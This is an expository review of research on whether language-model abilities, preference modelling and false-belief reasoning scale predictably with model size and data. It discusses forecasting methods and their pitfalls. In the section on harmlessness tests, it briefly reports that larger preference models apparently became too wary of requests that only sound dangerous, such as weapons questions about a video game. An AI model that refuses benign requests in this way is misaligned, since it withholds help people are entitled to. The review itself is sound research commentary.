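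Zhao and colleagues also found a case where chance determined which rule a network learned. They trained small networks to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a cruder one based on word order. On test sentences that distinguished the two rules, most of the larger networks always followed the correct one, but a few always followed the cruder one. Human comparisons can be ambiguous in the same way. If longer answers are usually more helpful, a preference model could learn to reward either length or helpfulness.

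### How often do the trends hold?

Downstream tasks are the tests people care about, as opposed to text prediction. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 of them from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. On 18 tasks (39%), accuracy followed a simple curve as pretraining loss fell. On the other 28, the models improved abruptly or erratically, showed no trend, got worse, or changed direction.

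All 46 tasks came from one study, so 39% is not the probability that a new ability will scale predictably. More worryingly, the trends changed easily. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that a second study had also used, and three scaled differently there. One test of common sense gave a clean curve in one study and an irregular one in the other, which offered the models fewer answer choices. Another test showed a clear upward trend in the first study but none in the second, apparently because the second study's models were too similar in loss.

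Researchers use the term inverse scaling when larger models do worse, and U-shaped scaling when performance falls and then recovers. Suppose a test requires a model to end a famous proverb with a different last word. A small model hasn't memorized the proverb and sometimes gets the new word right. A larger one has memorized it so well that it writes the usual ending. A still larger one has also memorized it but follows the instruction. Something similar could happen with preferences. A larger model may have learned more thoroughly what most brothers like, and so do worse at predicting what an unusual brother likes, until it is large enough to weigh the evidence about him properly.

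Random variation can also produce a U-shape. When Zhao and colleagues trained networks to count, the average accuracy fell over some range of sizes as the networks grew wider, although the successful ones kept getting better. For example, suppose unsuccessful networks score zero. If 60% of small networks succeed with an accuracy of 70%, the average is 42%. If 40% of medium-sized networks succeed with an accuracy of 80%, the average falls to 32%. If 90% of large networks succeed with an accuracy of 90%, it rises to 81%.

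A model's loss on a task can fall without its accuracy improving. Marín (2025), in *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*, tested two families of open models on multiple-choice mathematics. As model size increased, loss on the task fell by 31%, from about 3.1 to 2.1, but accuracy stayed at 19–20%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Marín concludes that the models learned to give wrong answers confidently. However, if the loss refers to the correct answers, their typical probability rose from about 4.5% to 12%. The larger models may have learned to reply with one of the four options without learning which was right. The study used only 250 questions and models that were already old, so it is not evidence of a ceiling for current systems.

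### Better forecasting methods

Researchers tried to improve on these results in two 2026 papers. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to do the forecasting instead of using a simple formula. They trained it on 144 training runs of language models with between 90 million and 1 billion parameters. From the first 20% of a new run, the network forecast the model's accuracy on 66 tasks over the remaining 80%, with an average error of 1.99 percentage points. The usual S-shaped formula had an average error of 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave it the true losses from the rest of the run, which a real forecaster would not have.

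The forecasts' margins of error were also about right, since the ranges meant to contain the true result 80% of the time did so 77.6% of the time. The network correctly predicted which of two models would finish with the better score in 76.6% of comparisons, against 63.7% for the formula. The method also worked on tasks and types of network that were absent from its training data.

One of the tasks, Social IQA, tests common sense about social situations. Forecasts of its scores were off by an average of only 0.81 points. Always guessing the average score from the training runs would have been off by only 2.37 points, so the scores varied little. The accuracy of these forecasts is therefore little evidence of whether anyone could forecast a large gain in social ability.

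Hu and colleagues also solved an easier problem than the one that matters most for emergence. Their network predicts the later part of a training run from the early part of the same run. A developer who wants to know what a model a hundred times larger could do has no early scores from that model. Roughly 90% of the improvement over the formula came from replacing it with a flexible forecaster that was given the task's past scores. If those scores have all been at chance, they contain little information about when the model will start to score above it.

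*Small-Scale Experiments* addresses forecasts from small models to larger ones, but for pretraining loss. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. The results depended mainly on how thoroughly they tuned the training settings, such as the size of each adjustment to the parameters. When they tried four combinations of settings at each size, they could not see a scaling law. With 64 they could see one, and with 256 they could forecast the larger model accurately. Small models are much more sensitive to these settings than larger ones, so a badly tuned small model can make the trend look irregular when it isn't.

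Even well-tuned forecasts became less accurate further beyond the measured sizes. Lourie and colleagues repeated the fit with different samples of runs. The resulting laws gave similar forecasts near the measured sizes but diverged far beyond them, because small errors greatly changed the estimated floor. In the earlier example of three models with losses of 3.00, 2.70 and 2.43, the formula that fits exactly has a floor of zero. If a slightly unlucky run had given 2.44 instead of 2.43, the floor would have been 0.75. This would raise the forecast for a model ten times larger only from 2.19 to 2.21, but the forecast for one 10,000 times larger would rise from 1.59 to 1.70.

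Lourie and colleagues argue that pretraining loss is nevertheless a good guide to which of two designs is better, because models with the same loss have much the same abilities if they learned from the same data. This agrees with Du and colleagues. But developers can't predict from the loss alone which abilities a model will have, and comparing losses is unreliable when the training data differ. For example, adding a million advice columns to the training text may improve preference modelling a good deal without changing the average loss much.

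### Why size alone is no longer enough

Post-training can make the same network much more or less capable. In the experiment with half a billion parameters, Zhao and colleagues varied the share of exam questions in the further training. With 5%, most versions failed to use the multiple-choice format. With 10%, they split into two groups, and with more than 20%, they all learned it. Zhao and colleagues also cite work by Snell and others in which training on a particular task made the ability to do it appear in smaller models. An ability that seems to need a large model may therefore only need more examples of the task in training.

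Developers also cannot assume that post-training will affect a large model as it affects a small one. In the work that Wei and colleagues collected, training on instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only at around 100 billion, though another team soon got good results from this training with smaller models of a different design. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering also helped only at around 100 billion parameters. A developer who had tried either method on a small model would have had reason to abandon it.

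Forecasting from scale is also difficult because a model's score depends on how much computation it uses when answering. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), notes that learning while a model is in use plays a growing part alongside learning during training. If a model solves a problem on 30% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, ten attempts have a 97% chance of including at least one correct solution. With a reliable check, such as running a program, the system can return that solution. The same network then scores 30% or 97%, depending on whether the developer allows one attempt or ten.

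This method should help less with preferences, because there is rarely a reliable way to check them. A system can write ten birthday suggestions and pick the one that a preference model scores highest, but this favours suggestions that the preference model has overrated. More computation could still help a system to reason from what it knows about Tom, or to ask a useful question. A forecast should treat this benefit separately from the effect of the network's parameter count.

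### What a claim of predictable emergence should include

Anyone who claims that an ability such as preference modelling emerges predictably should meet five conditions.

1. Choose the metric before seeing the results, and report a continuous measure alongside accuracy. The test also has to be large enough. On a two-way test, it takes about 2,400 pairs to distinguish an accuracy of 52% reliably from chance.

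2. Use a wide range of scales, and say whether the range refers to parameters, data or computation. If every model in the range is at chance, a forecast of when the ability will appear needs some other evidence, such as a steady rise in the probability of the correct answer.

3. Publish the forecast, with a margin of error, before testing it on models larger than any used to make it. It should beat a simple guess, such as that the larger model will score the same as the last one.

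4. Train several models from different seeds at each size where this is affordable, and report how many acquired the ability. If 30% of runs succeed, three runs will all fail about a third of the time, while ten runs will all fail only about 3% of the time.

5. Keep the training data fixed as the models grow, along with the post-training and the computation allowed for each answer. If any of these has to change, vary it separately, so that readers can tell whether the gain came from size or from something else.

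## Do preference models improve predictably with size and data?

As preference models grow and train on more data, they get better at spotting flawed answers fairly predictably, but they improve much less predictably at guessing which of two acceptable answers a person will prefer.

### The first formula

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, compared three ways of teaching language models what a good answer is, using seven model sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The models learned to imitate good answers, to tell right answers from wrong ones, or to rank answers of many degrees of quality, such as more and less popular replies on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Ranking worked much better than imitation and improved somewhat faster with size. Learning to tell right from wrong scaled little better than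 imitation.

Human comparisons are expensive, but large models needed far fewer of them when they were first trained on public data. This data consisted of votes on Stack Exchange and the forum site Reddit, and Wikipedia edits reverted as vandalism. The extra training helped even when the public data had little in common with the human comparisons. For example, training on rankings of Stack Exchange answers helped a model judge summaries.

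Four months later, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, published a formula for the accuracy of preference models. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model that offered two replies at each turn, and picked the more helpful one. For these choices, accuracy was roughly:

accuracy = 0.72 + 0.007 log(P/10^11) + 0.015 log(D/80,000)

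P is the number of parameters and D is the number of comparisons. A model with 100 billion parameters and 80,000 comparisons should therefore agree with the crowdworkers 72% of the time. The formula doesn't specify the base of its logarithm, which makes a large difference to the forecast:

| | Natural logarithm | Base 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from ten times the parameters | 1.6 points | 0.7 points |
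| Gain from ten times the comparisons | 3.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Comparisons needed for 80% accuracy with 100 billion parameters | 17 million | 17 billion |

Machine learning researchers usually mean the natural logarithm by "log", so the first column is more likely to be right. With either logarithm, using ten times as many comparisons raises accuracy about twice as much as using ten times as many parameters. The formula can't hold indefinitely, because it would eventually give an accuracy above 100%.

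The trend also failed to carry over to other data. When Bai and colleagues trained preference models on people's choices between summaries, the models' behaviour changed sharply between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters, and no simple formula fitted the results. They suspected this was because a model with 6 billion parameters had written the summaries. Perhaps a preference model must be nearly as capable as the model that wrote the summaries to tell which is better. If so, the threshold would rise as chatbots improve, and a trend measured on today's answers would overestimate how well preference models will judge future ones. Researchers could test this by training the same preference models on summaries written by models of several sizes.

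Their preference models were also less accurate when both replies had high scores, which fits this suspicion. This may be because better replies are harder to tell apart, but Bai and colleagues point out that their data also contained fewer such replies and that two high scores tend to be close together.

Size helped models learn to judge both helpfulness and harmlessness. Preference models trained only to reward helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. Training on both solved this, and larger models were less sensitive to the balance between them. Giving harmlessness ten times as much weight raised the error rate on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest model, but by only 1.5% in the largest.

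### Fifteen million votes

In the WorldPM study, Wang and colleagues trained preference models on far more data, using 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, where users vote answers up or down. They treated the answer with more net votes in each pair as the preferred one, and counted the questioner's acceptance of an answer as an extra vote. They trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on each pair only once, and tracked their loss on 12 tests from other sources. The loss is the average Bradley–Terry penalty, so lower is better.

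| What the model has to do | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot a flawed answer (3 tests) | Improves steadily | Improves steadily | Improves steadily |
| Recognise a correct answer (6 tests) | Doesn't improve | Improves slightly on two tests, gets worse on some harder ones | Improves on all six |
| Agree with subjective preferences (3 tests) | Doesn't improve with more data | Doesn't improve with more data | Doesn't improve with more data |

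In the tests of flawed answers, one answer in each pair contains a planted factual error, or is well written but incomplete or off topic. At every model size, the loss fell as a power law in the amount of training data. Earlier researchers had found that preference models often wrongly prefer such answers, and Wang and colleagues conclude that those models may simply have had too little training data.

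The tests of correct answers cover programming, mathematics, science and following instructions, with a known solution or an automatic check to decide which answer is right. Wang and colleagues call the pattern emergent because only the largest model improved throughout. Right-or-wrong scoring can't have produced this pattern, because the measure is the loss. But a model's loss can also rise when it becomes more confident in the same mistakes, without making more of them. Three model sizes are also too few to show whether the ability arrives suddenly. The middle model improved slightly on two tests, which suggests that the ability may spread gradually from easier questions to harder ones.

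Size should also matter because larger models learn more from pretraining on text, which is where a preference model gets most of its knowledge of the subjects it judges. Deciding which of two answers to a graduate physics question is right, for example, requires knowing some physics.

The subjective tests use votes from visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers; trained annotators' ratings from the HelpSteer2 dataset; and GPT-4's judgements. More training data did not lower the loss on any of these tests. The smallest model differed clearly from the other two, but the 72-billion-parameter model was not noticeably better than the 7-billion-parameter one.

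On a separate test of harmlessness, the loss fell during training for the smallest model, levelled off for the middle one and rose for the largest. Extrapolating from the smallest model would have predicted the wrong direction for the largest. Wang and colleagues suggest that the larger models became too wary of requests that only sound dangerous, such as questions about weapons in a video game.

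### Does style explain the missing trend?

Wang and colleagues think their models' stylistic preferences diverged from those of the people and systems whose choices made up the subjective tests. Stack Exchange users tend to vote for longer answers, and the models first learned to rely on length even more than the voters did. Very early in training, they predicted the voters' choice 82% of the time when it was the longer answer, but only 57% of the time when it was the shorter one. With more training, the first figure stayed about the same and the second rose slowly as the models learned to recognise good short answers.

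Even at the start, the models did not judge by length alone. A model that always picked the longer answer would have scored 100% on the first group and 0% on the second.

This improvement could lower a model's score on a test whose raters like long answers. If a model becomes better at judging content but also stops favouring length, it will agree with these raters more often about content and less often about length, and the two changes may cancel out.

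To separate them, Wang and colleagues measured how much the two answers in each pair differed in length and in their use of lists, headings and bold type. They then combined these differences with the difference in the model's scores, using the weights that best fitted the choices in the test. This accounts for the raters' taste in style in every model's predictions, so any remaining differences between models should come from something else.

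After the correction, the largest model did better than the middle one on the subjective tests, except on GPT-4's judgements, where it did slightly worse. Size therefore seems to help, but more training data still brought no improvement, which Wang and colleagues call an open question.

The correction hardly changed the results on the test rated by trained annotators, so style can't explain why the models failed to improve on it. Wang and colleagues suspect that Stack Exchange voters and the annotators also disagree about other things. This is plausible, since people who vote on programming answers may value different qualities from people who want help with a wedding speech. But a suspicion that covers every unmeasured difference would be hard to refute, so it needs its own test. Researchers could, for example, ask Stack Exchange voters to rate the same pairs as the annotators.

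In another experiment, the benefit of more training data depended on which AI judge assessed the results. A chatbot wrote 256 answers to each question, and preference models selected the ones they scored highest. Two AI judges then assessed the selected answers. Alpaca Eval was told to pick the output that was best from a human perspective, and Arena Hard was told to value answers that were helpful, relevant and concise. The largest preference model did best on Alpaca Eval after 600,000 training pairs, but kept improving on Arena Hard until about 10 million.

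### A sudden drop in the loss

At about 12.6 million pairs, the training loss of the 72-billion-parameter model suddenly fell. The gradients, which determine how much each batch of examples changes the parameters, spiked briefly at the same time. Wang and colleagues call this a "moment of epiphany" and suggest that the model had learned a more general way to represent preferences.

The model had not seen any pair before, so it can't have improved by memorising repeated examples. But one run is not enough to show that it discovered anything. Training large networks is sometimes unstable, and an unusual batch of examples can cause a spike. With the pairs in another order, the same model might have had its drop much earlier or not at all. Chance affected which of Zhao and colleagues' small networks acquired an ability, and nobody knows whether large preference models vary as much.

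If the model did learn a better representation, its results on other tests should have improved at the same point. Wang and colleagues provide a partial check, because they saved the model after 5, 10 and 15 million pairs and trained each version further on two smaller sets of comparisons. The versions with more forum training generally did better, but the gains were already substantial at 5 million pairs, long before the drop at 12.6 million. Much of the benefit of the forum data therefore did not depend on whatever happened at that point.

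### The ceiling set by disagreement

A preference model's accuracy can also stop rising because people disagree. Suppose 75% of raters prefer one answer and 25% prefer the other for every pair in a test, and the test records the choice of one rater picked at random. A model that always chooses the majority's favourite will be right 75% of the time, and without information about the particular rater, no model can do better, however large it is and however much data it has.

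This limit comes from the way the test records preferences. If three raters judged each pair and the test recorded their majority verdict, the verdict would match the general majority more often:

0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 ≈ 84%

The best possible model would then score 84%, and could approach 100% with very many raters. A score of 70% may therefore be excellent on one test and mediocre on another.

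Measuring how often two raters agree helps to estimate the ceiling. In the example above, they would agree on 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of pairs. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed on about 63% of roughly 320 pairs. They considered this poor and noted that similar projects had achieved better agreement.

If every pair were equally controversial, 63% agreement between two raters would mean that about 76% of raters took the majority's side on each pair, so the ceiling would be about 76%. If instead everyone agreed on 26% of the pairs and split evenly on the rest, two raters would still agree 63% of the time, but the ceiling would be only 63%. The true ceiling could be anywhere between these figures, and finding it would take several ratings of each pair.

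The 72% in the formula could therefore be within a few points of the maximum or further below it. The estimate of agreement is rough, since a sample of 320 pairs has a margin of error of about five points. Bai and colleagues also suspected that these pairs were unrepresentative, because their preference model scored several points lower on them than on the full test.

A preference model can still be a better judge than most people. Bai and colleagues' best model scored 86% on a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness that Askell and colleagues wrote, while people averaged 75%. Disagreement among raters did not limit the model's score, because the test counted the answer its writers intended as correct, rather than a random rater's choice. A model that learns from many raters can average out their individual lapses, but not a mistake that most of them make. The best model's most confident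 errors on this test involved dishonest answers. For example, it strongly preferred a detailed but subtly wrong account of American presidential elections to an admission of ignorance.

Raters may also be unable to see the differences that a preference model would need to learn. Askell and colleagues had contractors chat with pairs of language models and choose the better replies. The contractors' preference for larger models grew steadily with the logarithm of size up to 13 billion parameters, but they showed little preference between the 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models. Askell and colleagues did not believe that these two models were equally capable and blamed the raters, who had only simple instructions and a reason to finish quickly. The raters might instead have noticed the differences and not cared, in which case their choices accurately reflected their preferences.

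Disagreement doesn't fully explain why the WorldPM models failed to improve on subjective tests. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 800,000 Stack Exchange pairs predicted 63% of Chatbot Arena votes. The best model in the study, which had 72 billion parameters and further training on other comparisons, predicted 68%. So the smaller model had not reached the limit set by disagreement, and Stack Exchange votes lacked some of the information it needed to improve.

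*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes an experiment with a consistent rater, a preference model with 70 billion parameters that chose between answers. The experimenters trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its choices, then studied what happened when a system optimised its answers for the smaller models' scores. One type of formula, based on the square root of a logarithm, fitted the results well for all three sizes, and still fitted when the choices contained noise.

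This suggests that random inconsistency doesn't make scaling unpredictable. But human disagreement is often systematic, since some people reliably prefer short answers and others long ones. An artificial rater with a single fixed taste doesn't reproduce this kind of disagreement.

### Better data or a larger model?

The source of the comparisons can matter more than the size of the model. Wang and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, each on 800,000 pairs from a different forum. The Reddit model predicted 55% of Chatbot Arena votes, the Quora model 60%, and the Stack Exchange model 63%. On RewardBench, which tests whether a preference model picks the better of two answers, they scored 77%, 69% and 84% respectively.

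The subject of the comparisons made surprisingly little difference. A model trained only on the mathematics section of Stack Exchange predicted Chatbot Arena votes as well as one trained on the whole site. Pairs whose answers differed by one or two votes were also as useful as pairs that differed by more than ten. Wang and colleagues conclude that human preferences transfer across subjects, but their results show this only for preferences that mathematicians and chatbot users share, such as a liking for clear answers that address the question.

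Cleaning the data seemed to help most with the worse forum, Quora. Wang and colleagues used an existing 72-billion-parameter preference model to score the Quora pairs, and discarded every pair where its ranking differed from the voters'. Training on only the remaining pairs raised a model's RewardBench score from 69% to 85%. The same filtering added only half a point for Stack Exchange, whose moderators already remove many poor answers.

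The filter would have helped even if the votes had been meaningless, so the improvement doesn't show that it removed bad votes. Suppose the voters had tossed coins. The filter would keep the pairs where the coin agreed with the large preference model, so the remaining labels would all be that model's own opinions, and the smaller model would learn to copy them. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about filtering. They also trained models on the discarded pairs, and these models preferred the wrong answer on most tests, as we would expect if they had learned the reverse of the large model's opinions. Wang and colleagues argue that developers should therefore keep the apparent contradictions, as genuine human preferences. But the experiment would have come out the same way with coin tosses, so it can't show whether the discarded votes were genuine preferences or mistakes.

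The study also allows a comparison of size with data. The table gives the accuracy, after the correction for style, of models that Wang and colleagues trained without the forum stage. Each cell shows the change from 7 to 72 billion parameters:

| Training data | Chatbot Arena votes | Knowledge questions | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, about 7,000 comparisons | 63.3% → 64.8% | 63.6% → 70.2% | 72.7% → 69.4% |
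| UltraFeedback, about 100,000 | 63.2% → 65.1% | 65.6% → 72.4% | 69.7% → 69.6% |
| RLHFlow, about 800,000 | 66.2% → 68.1% | 68.0% → 79.0% | 62.9% → 60.5% |

The larger model was much better at recognising correct answers to knowledge questions, but only 1.5 to 2 points better at predicting people's votes. It was slightly worse on harmlessness, and so were the models trained on the larger collections. The number of comparisons doesn't fully explain the difference between collections. UltraFeedback has about 14 times as many as HelpSteer2, but the smaller model predicted people's votes no better when trained on it.

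These results also provide a rough test of the 2022 formula. With natural logarithms, the formula predicts a gain of 1.6 points from ten times as many parameters, which is close to the gain seen with the votes. But it predicts a gain of 7 points from increasing the number of comparisons from 7,000 to 800,000, and the actual gain was about 3. With base-10 logarithms, it is about right for the gain from data but predicts less than half of the gain from model size. Neither version fits both gains, although the collections differ in more than size and the formula came from other data.

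Preference models of about the same size can have different strengths, so a developer can't always choose between them by parameter count. Wang and colleagues also tested two leading existing models. Athene, with 70 billion parameters, predicted 66% of Chatbot Arena votes, and a Qwen model with 72 billion predicted 64%. On tests with known correct answers, Qwen did better, scoring 73% to Athene's 71%.

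A judge that reasons before giving a verdict might do better than one that answers immediately. Arena Hard's judge has to write its own answer before it compares the others, while Alpaca Eval's judge gives only a short explanation. That may be why the largest WorldPM model improved for longer with Arena Hard, but the judges' instructions also set different criteria. To measure the effect of reasoning, researchers would have to keep the criteria the same.

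Preference models gain most from size on objective tasks, where developers least need them. Wang and colleagues observe that programs can now check many answers in mathematics and coding, and that retrieving documents helps to check facts. Preference models remain indispensable for subjective questions, but the researchers expect better ways of collecting and modelling people's judgements to help more there than further training on forum votes. Training on forum votes was still useful preparation for learning from HelpSteer2. It raised the share of votes that a 7-billion-parameter model predicted correctly from 63.3% to 64.9%, and one of the model's scores for spotting flawed answers from 79% to 87%.

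### How much data do diverse values need?

The models in these experiments learned from mixtures of many people's values, and a wider range of values should require more data. In *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*, Im and Li (2025) worked out how much more for a simplified case of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on human comparisons without a separate preference model. The chatbot's implicit score for an answer depends on how much training has raised the probability of that answer. The chatbot has learned a comparison correctly if the preferred answer has the higher score.

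In their theory, each value has one group of examples that express it and another that oppose it. For example, a cautious person would agree with "I prefer to play it safe", and someone who likes taking risks would not. The network represents each value as a separate direction, at right angles to all the others. With K values and Q examples in each group, Im and Li show that under certain conditions the error on new examples is at most:

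2KQ² × e^(−Q/45)

For this bound to fall below 5%, each group needs about 880 examples if there are ten values, 995 if there are 100, and 1,110 if there are 1,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of values adds only about 115 examples per group. But because the number of groups also grows, the total rises from about 18,000 examples for ten values to 200,000 for 100 and 2.2 million for 1,000.

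These figures show how the bound grows, and are not a practical estimate. An upper limit on the error shows how much data would be enough, but a real network might need much less. The theorem also guarantees the bound only with a certain probability. For ten values, the formula for that probability is above zero only when each group has at least about 160,000 examples.

To test the theory on a real network, Im and Li trained a Llama 2 model on statements expressing between one and 16 personality traits and opinions. With more traits, the gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers grew more slowly, as the theory predicts. However, they compared the models after the same number of training steps, so each trait had a smaller share of the training when there were more traits. We would expect that alone to slow progress on each one. After removing what all the statements had in common,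 they also found that the network's directions for ten of the traits were nearly at right angles to each other, which supports one of the theory's main assumptions.

A more serious limitation is that diversity in this theory means a large number of separate values, each with its own examples and a fixed correct answer, so the theory doesn't cover people who disagree about the same pair. If customers were evenly split between pens and whisky, more comparisons would only measure the split more precisely.

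## Do larger language models get better at tracking what others believe?

Larger language models are better at working out what a character in a story believes, but they are also more likely to treat the character as mistaken. This raises their scores on false-belief tasks and lowers their scores on stories in which the character knows the truth.

### A dispute over small changes

The psychologist Michal Kosinski suggested in 2023 that theory of mind may have emerged spontaneously in large language models. He based this on 40 false-belief tasks, according to *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026).

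Tomer Ullman replied the same year that trivial changes to such stories could make a model fail. One such change makes the container transparent. If Anne moved Sally's marble to a glass jar, Sally would see it as soon as she came back. Anyone who understands why Sally normally looks in the basket would realize this, but a network that has only learned how such stories usually end would still answer "the basket".

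Strachan and colleagues (2024) gave models five kinds of theory-of-mind test. Large commercial models did about as well as adults, as Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn note in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026).

Tests of commercial models could not settle the dispute, because most developers don't disclose their models' sizes or training data. Outside researchers therefore couldn't check whether the test stories were in a model's training data, or measure how much its size mattered.

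Three studies from 2026 avoided these problems by using models whose details are public. Trott, Taylor and colleagues tested 41 models in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, and Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 17. Rivière, Jones and Trott followed two families of models through their training in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*. All three studies used the same 192 short stories, which Trott and others wrote for a 2023 study. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched the training data that developers had published and concluded that it did not contain the stories.

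### One story in four versions

In one story, Ed comes home, puts his keys in the hall and leaves his bag in the study. Seana then arrives and moves the keys to the study. Ed watches her do this in the true-belief versions but not in the false-belief versions. The story ends with an unfinished sentence, either "Ed thinks the keys are in the" or "Ed goes to get the keys from the". The researchers compare the probabilities that a model assigns to "hall" and "study".

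The right answer is the hall if Ed missed the move and the study if he saw it. The choice between "thinks" and "goes to get" should make no difference.

There are 12 such stories, each in 16 versions. Some versions change the order in which the story mentions the two rooms, so a model can't succeed by always naming the first room or the last. Guessing would be right half the time.

The true-belief versions are needed to detect a model that always chooses the old location, which would get every false-belief version right without tracking anyone's beliefs.

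### How much does size help?

Trott and colleagues compared the models with 613 people, who each read one story. The people chose the right location 82.7% of the time. The models averaged 56.4%, and the best model reached 74.5%. What the character had seen had a statistically significant effect on the answers of 14 of the 41 models, always in the right direction.

Each tenfold increase in parameters was associated with an increase in accuracy of about 8 percentage points. Neither the amount of training text nor the use of instruction training had a significant effect after controlling for model size. Together, the three factors explained less than half of the variation in accuracy between models.

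Larger models are more likely to do well on these stories, but size is a poor basis for forecasting a particular model's score. The best model had 13 billion parameters and beat models more than twice its size. If the trend held, a model ten times as large should score about 82%, as well as people do. But Trott and colleagues ran seven further models, most with 70 billion parameters or more, and the best scored 73.4%.

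The larger models also gave answers more like people's, but even the best-matching model accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in people's answers across stories. No model's probabilities fully explained why people's answers depended on what the character had seen.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that the effect of size depends on whether the character is mistaken. Larger models did much better on false-belief stories and worse on true-belief ones. Their results for the OLMo-2 family show the pattern most clearly. The table gives accuracy at the end of the main stage of pretraining:

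| Parameters | Ed missed the move, "thinks" | Ed missed the move, "goes to get" | Ed saw the move, "thinks" | Ed saw the move, "goes to get" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 29% | 25% | 75% | 77% |
| 7 billion | 56% | 4% | 69% | 100% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 54% | 19% | 90% |
| 32 billion | 98% | 83% | 35% | 75% |

Averaged over all four columns, accuracy rises steadily with model size, from 52% to 57%, 64% and 73%. The individual columns are much less orderly. When Ed missed the move and the story ends with "goes to get", accuracy falls from 25% to 4% before rising to 54% and 83%. Someone who had tested only the two smallest models would have predicted that a larger one would fail. This is a case of U-shaped scaling, although chance may have contributed because there was only one training run at each size.

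The 13-billion-parameter model's seemingly contradictory scores are explained by how often it chose the hall. With "thinks", it chose the hall in 94% of the versions where Ed was mistaken, but also in 81% of those where he wasn't, so its excellent score on false beliefs came mostly from answering "hall" regardless of what Ed had seen. With "goes to get", it chose the hall in 54% of the versions where Ed was mistaken and 10% of those where he wasn't. It got fewer false-belief versions right with this ending, but its answers depended far more on what Ed had seen.

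The gap between these two percentages is a better measure of belief tracking than the false-belief score alone. A model that ignored what Ed saw would have a gap of zero, and a perfect one would have a gap of 100 points:

| Parameters | Gap with "thinks" | Gap with "goes to get" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 4 points | 2 points |
| 7 billion | 25 points | 4 points |
| 13 billion | 13 points | 44 points |
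| 32 billion | 33 points | 58 points |

Larger models do much better by this measure, especially when the story ends with an action. True-belief scores fell more because larger models increasingly chose the old location than because they lost ability. People's accuracy of 82.7% corresponds to a gap of about 65 points, so even the largest of the four models fell short of them.

### Why "thinks" points to the old location

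If someone says "Nora thinks Tom is at home", we suspect the speaker is unsure where Tom is, or knows that he is out. A speaker who was sure he was at home would more naturally say that Nora knows it. Writers therefore often use "thinks" when somebody is wrong, and a network trained to predict their words should learn this association too. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that this association pushes models towards answering with the old location even when the story makes it clear that the character knows the new one.

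Trott and colleagues found the same effect in people. The word "thinks" multiplied people's odds of choosing the old location by about 2.8, close to the median for the 41 models. The models' average was higher because a few had very strong effects. The effect also tended to be stronger in larger models, so people are probably less susceptible to it than those models are. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested fewer models and found no clear increase with size.

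What the character had seen affected people's answers more than any model's. Learning from text does, however, seem to be enough for the word "thinks" to affect a model's answers as much as people's.

The effect is partly reasonable, because choosing "thinks" over "knows" in "Ed thinks the keys are in the" may suggest that Ed is wrong. A model that makes this inference is responding to what the writer seems to mean. But the story explicitly describes Ed watching Seana move the keys, and a reader keeping track of Ed should give that more weight than a single verb.

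To test whether the association causes the wrong answers, Kouwenhoven and colleagues steered a 7-billion-parameter chatbot version of OLMo-2. They built a direction, which they call a "think vector", by subtracting the model's hidden states for the "goes to get" versions from those for the matching "thinks" versions. They left out each story when testing on it so that the direction couldn't contain its answer.

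When they added the direction to versions with "goes to get", the model answered more as it did with "thinks". Its accuracy rose when Ed was mistaken and fell when he wasn't. Subtracting the direction had the opposite effect, and also improved the answers to true-belief versions with "thinks". But adding the direction to false-belief versions that already contained "thinks" reduced accuracy, perhaps because the word and the added direction together disrupt the model.

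The experiment shows that the wording of the last sentence drives the model's answers. It is weaker evidence that the verb itself is responsible, because the two endings differ in more than the verb. One describes where the keys are and the other describes an action. An ending such as "Ed knows the keys are in the" would help separate these explanations, since it describes a location without suggesting a mistake. Kouwenhoven and colleagues acknowledge that they used only two verbs and recommend trying more.

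### What models learn first

Rivière and colleagues tested saved versions of each model from different points in its training. Performing above chance required both a large enough model and enough training data. The Pythia models, with up to 12 billion parameters, were trained on only about 300 billion tokens and stayed at chance. The smallest OLMo-2 model, with 1 billion parameters, gained little from 4 trillion tokens. Only the OLMo-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved, and only late in pretraining.

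That is far more language than anyone reads or hears in a lifetime. It fits the nativist prediction that a network would need much more data than a child, although a child can also learn by watching people and interacting with them.

Pythia and OLMo-2 were trained on different text, so comparing them can't separate the effect of the amount of text from that of its quality. The improvement within a single OLMo-2 training run is better evidence that the amount matters.

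The timing is harder to establish, because two teams testing the same model with the same stories can disagree about when an ability appears if they choose different saved versions and different standards for success. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter model did better than chance after roughly 300 to 500 billion tokens, early in its pretraining, though its scores kept fluctuating. By comparison, it had learned most of the English grammar they tested within about 25 billion tokens.

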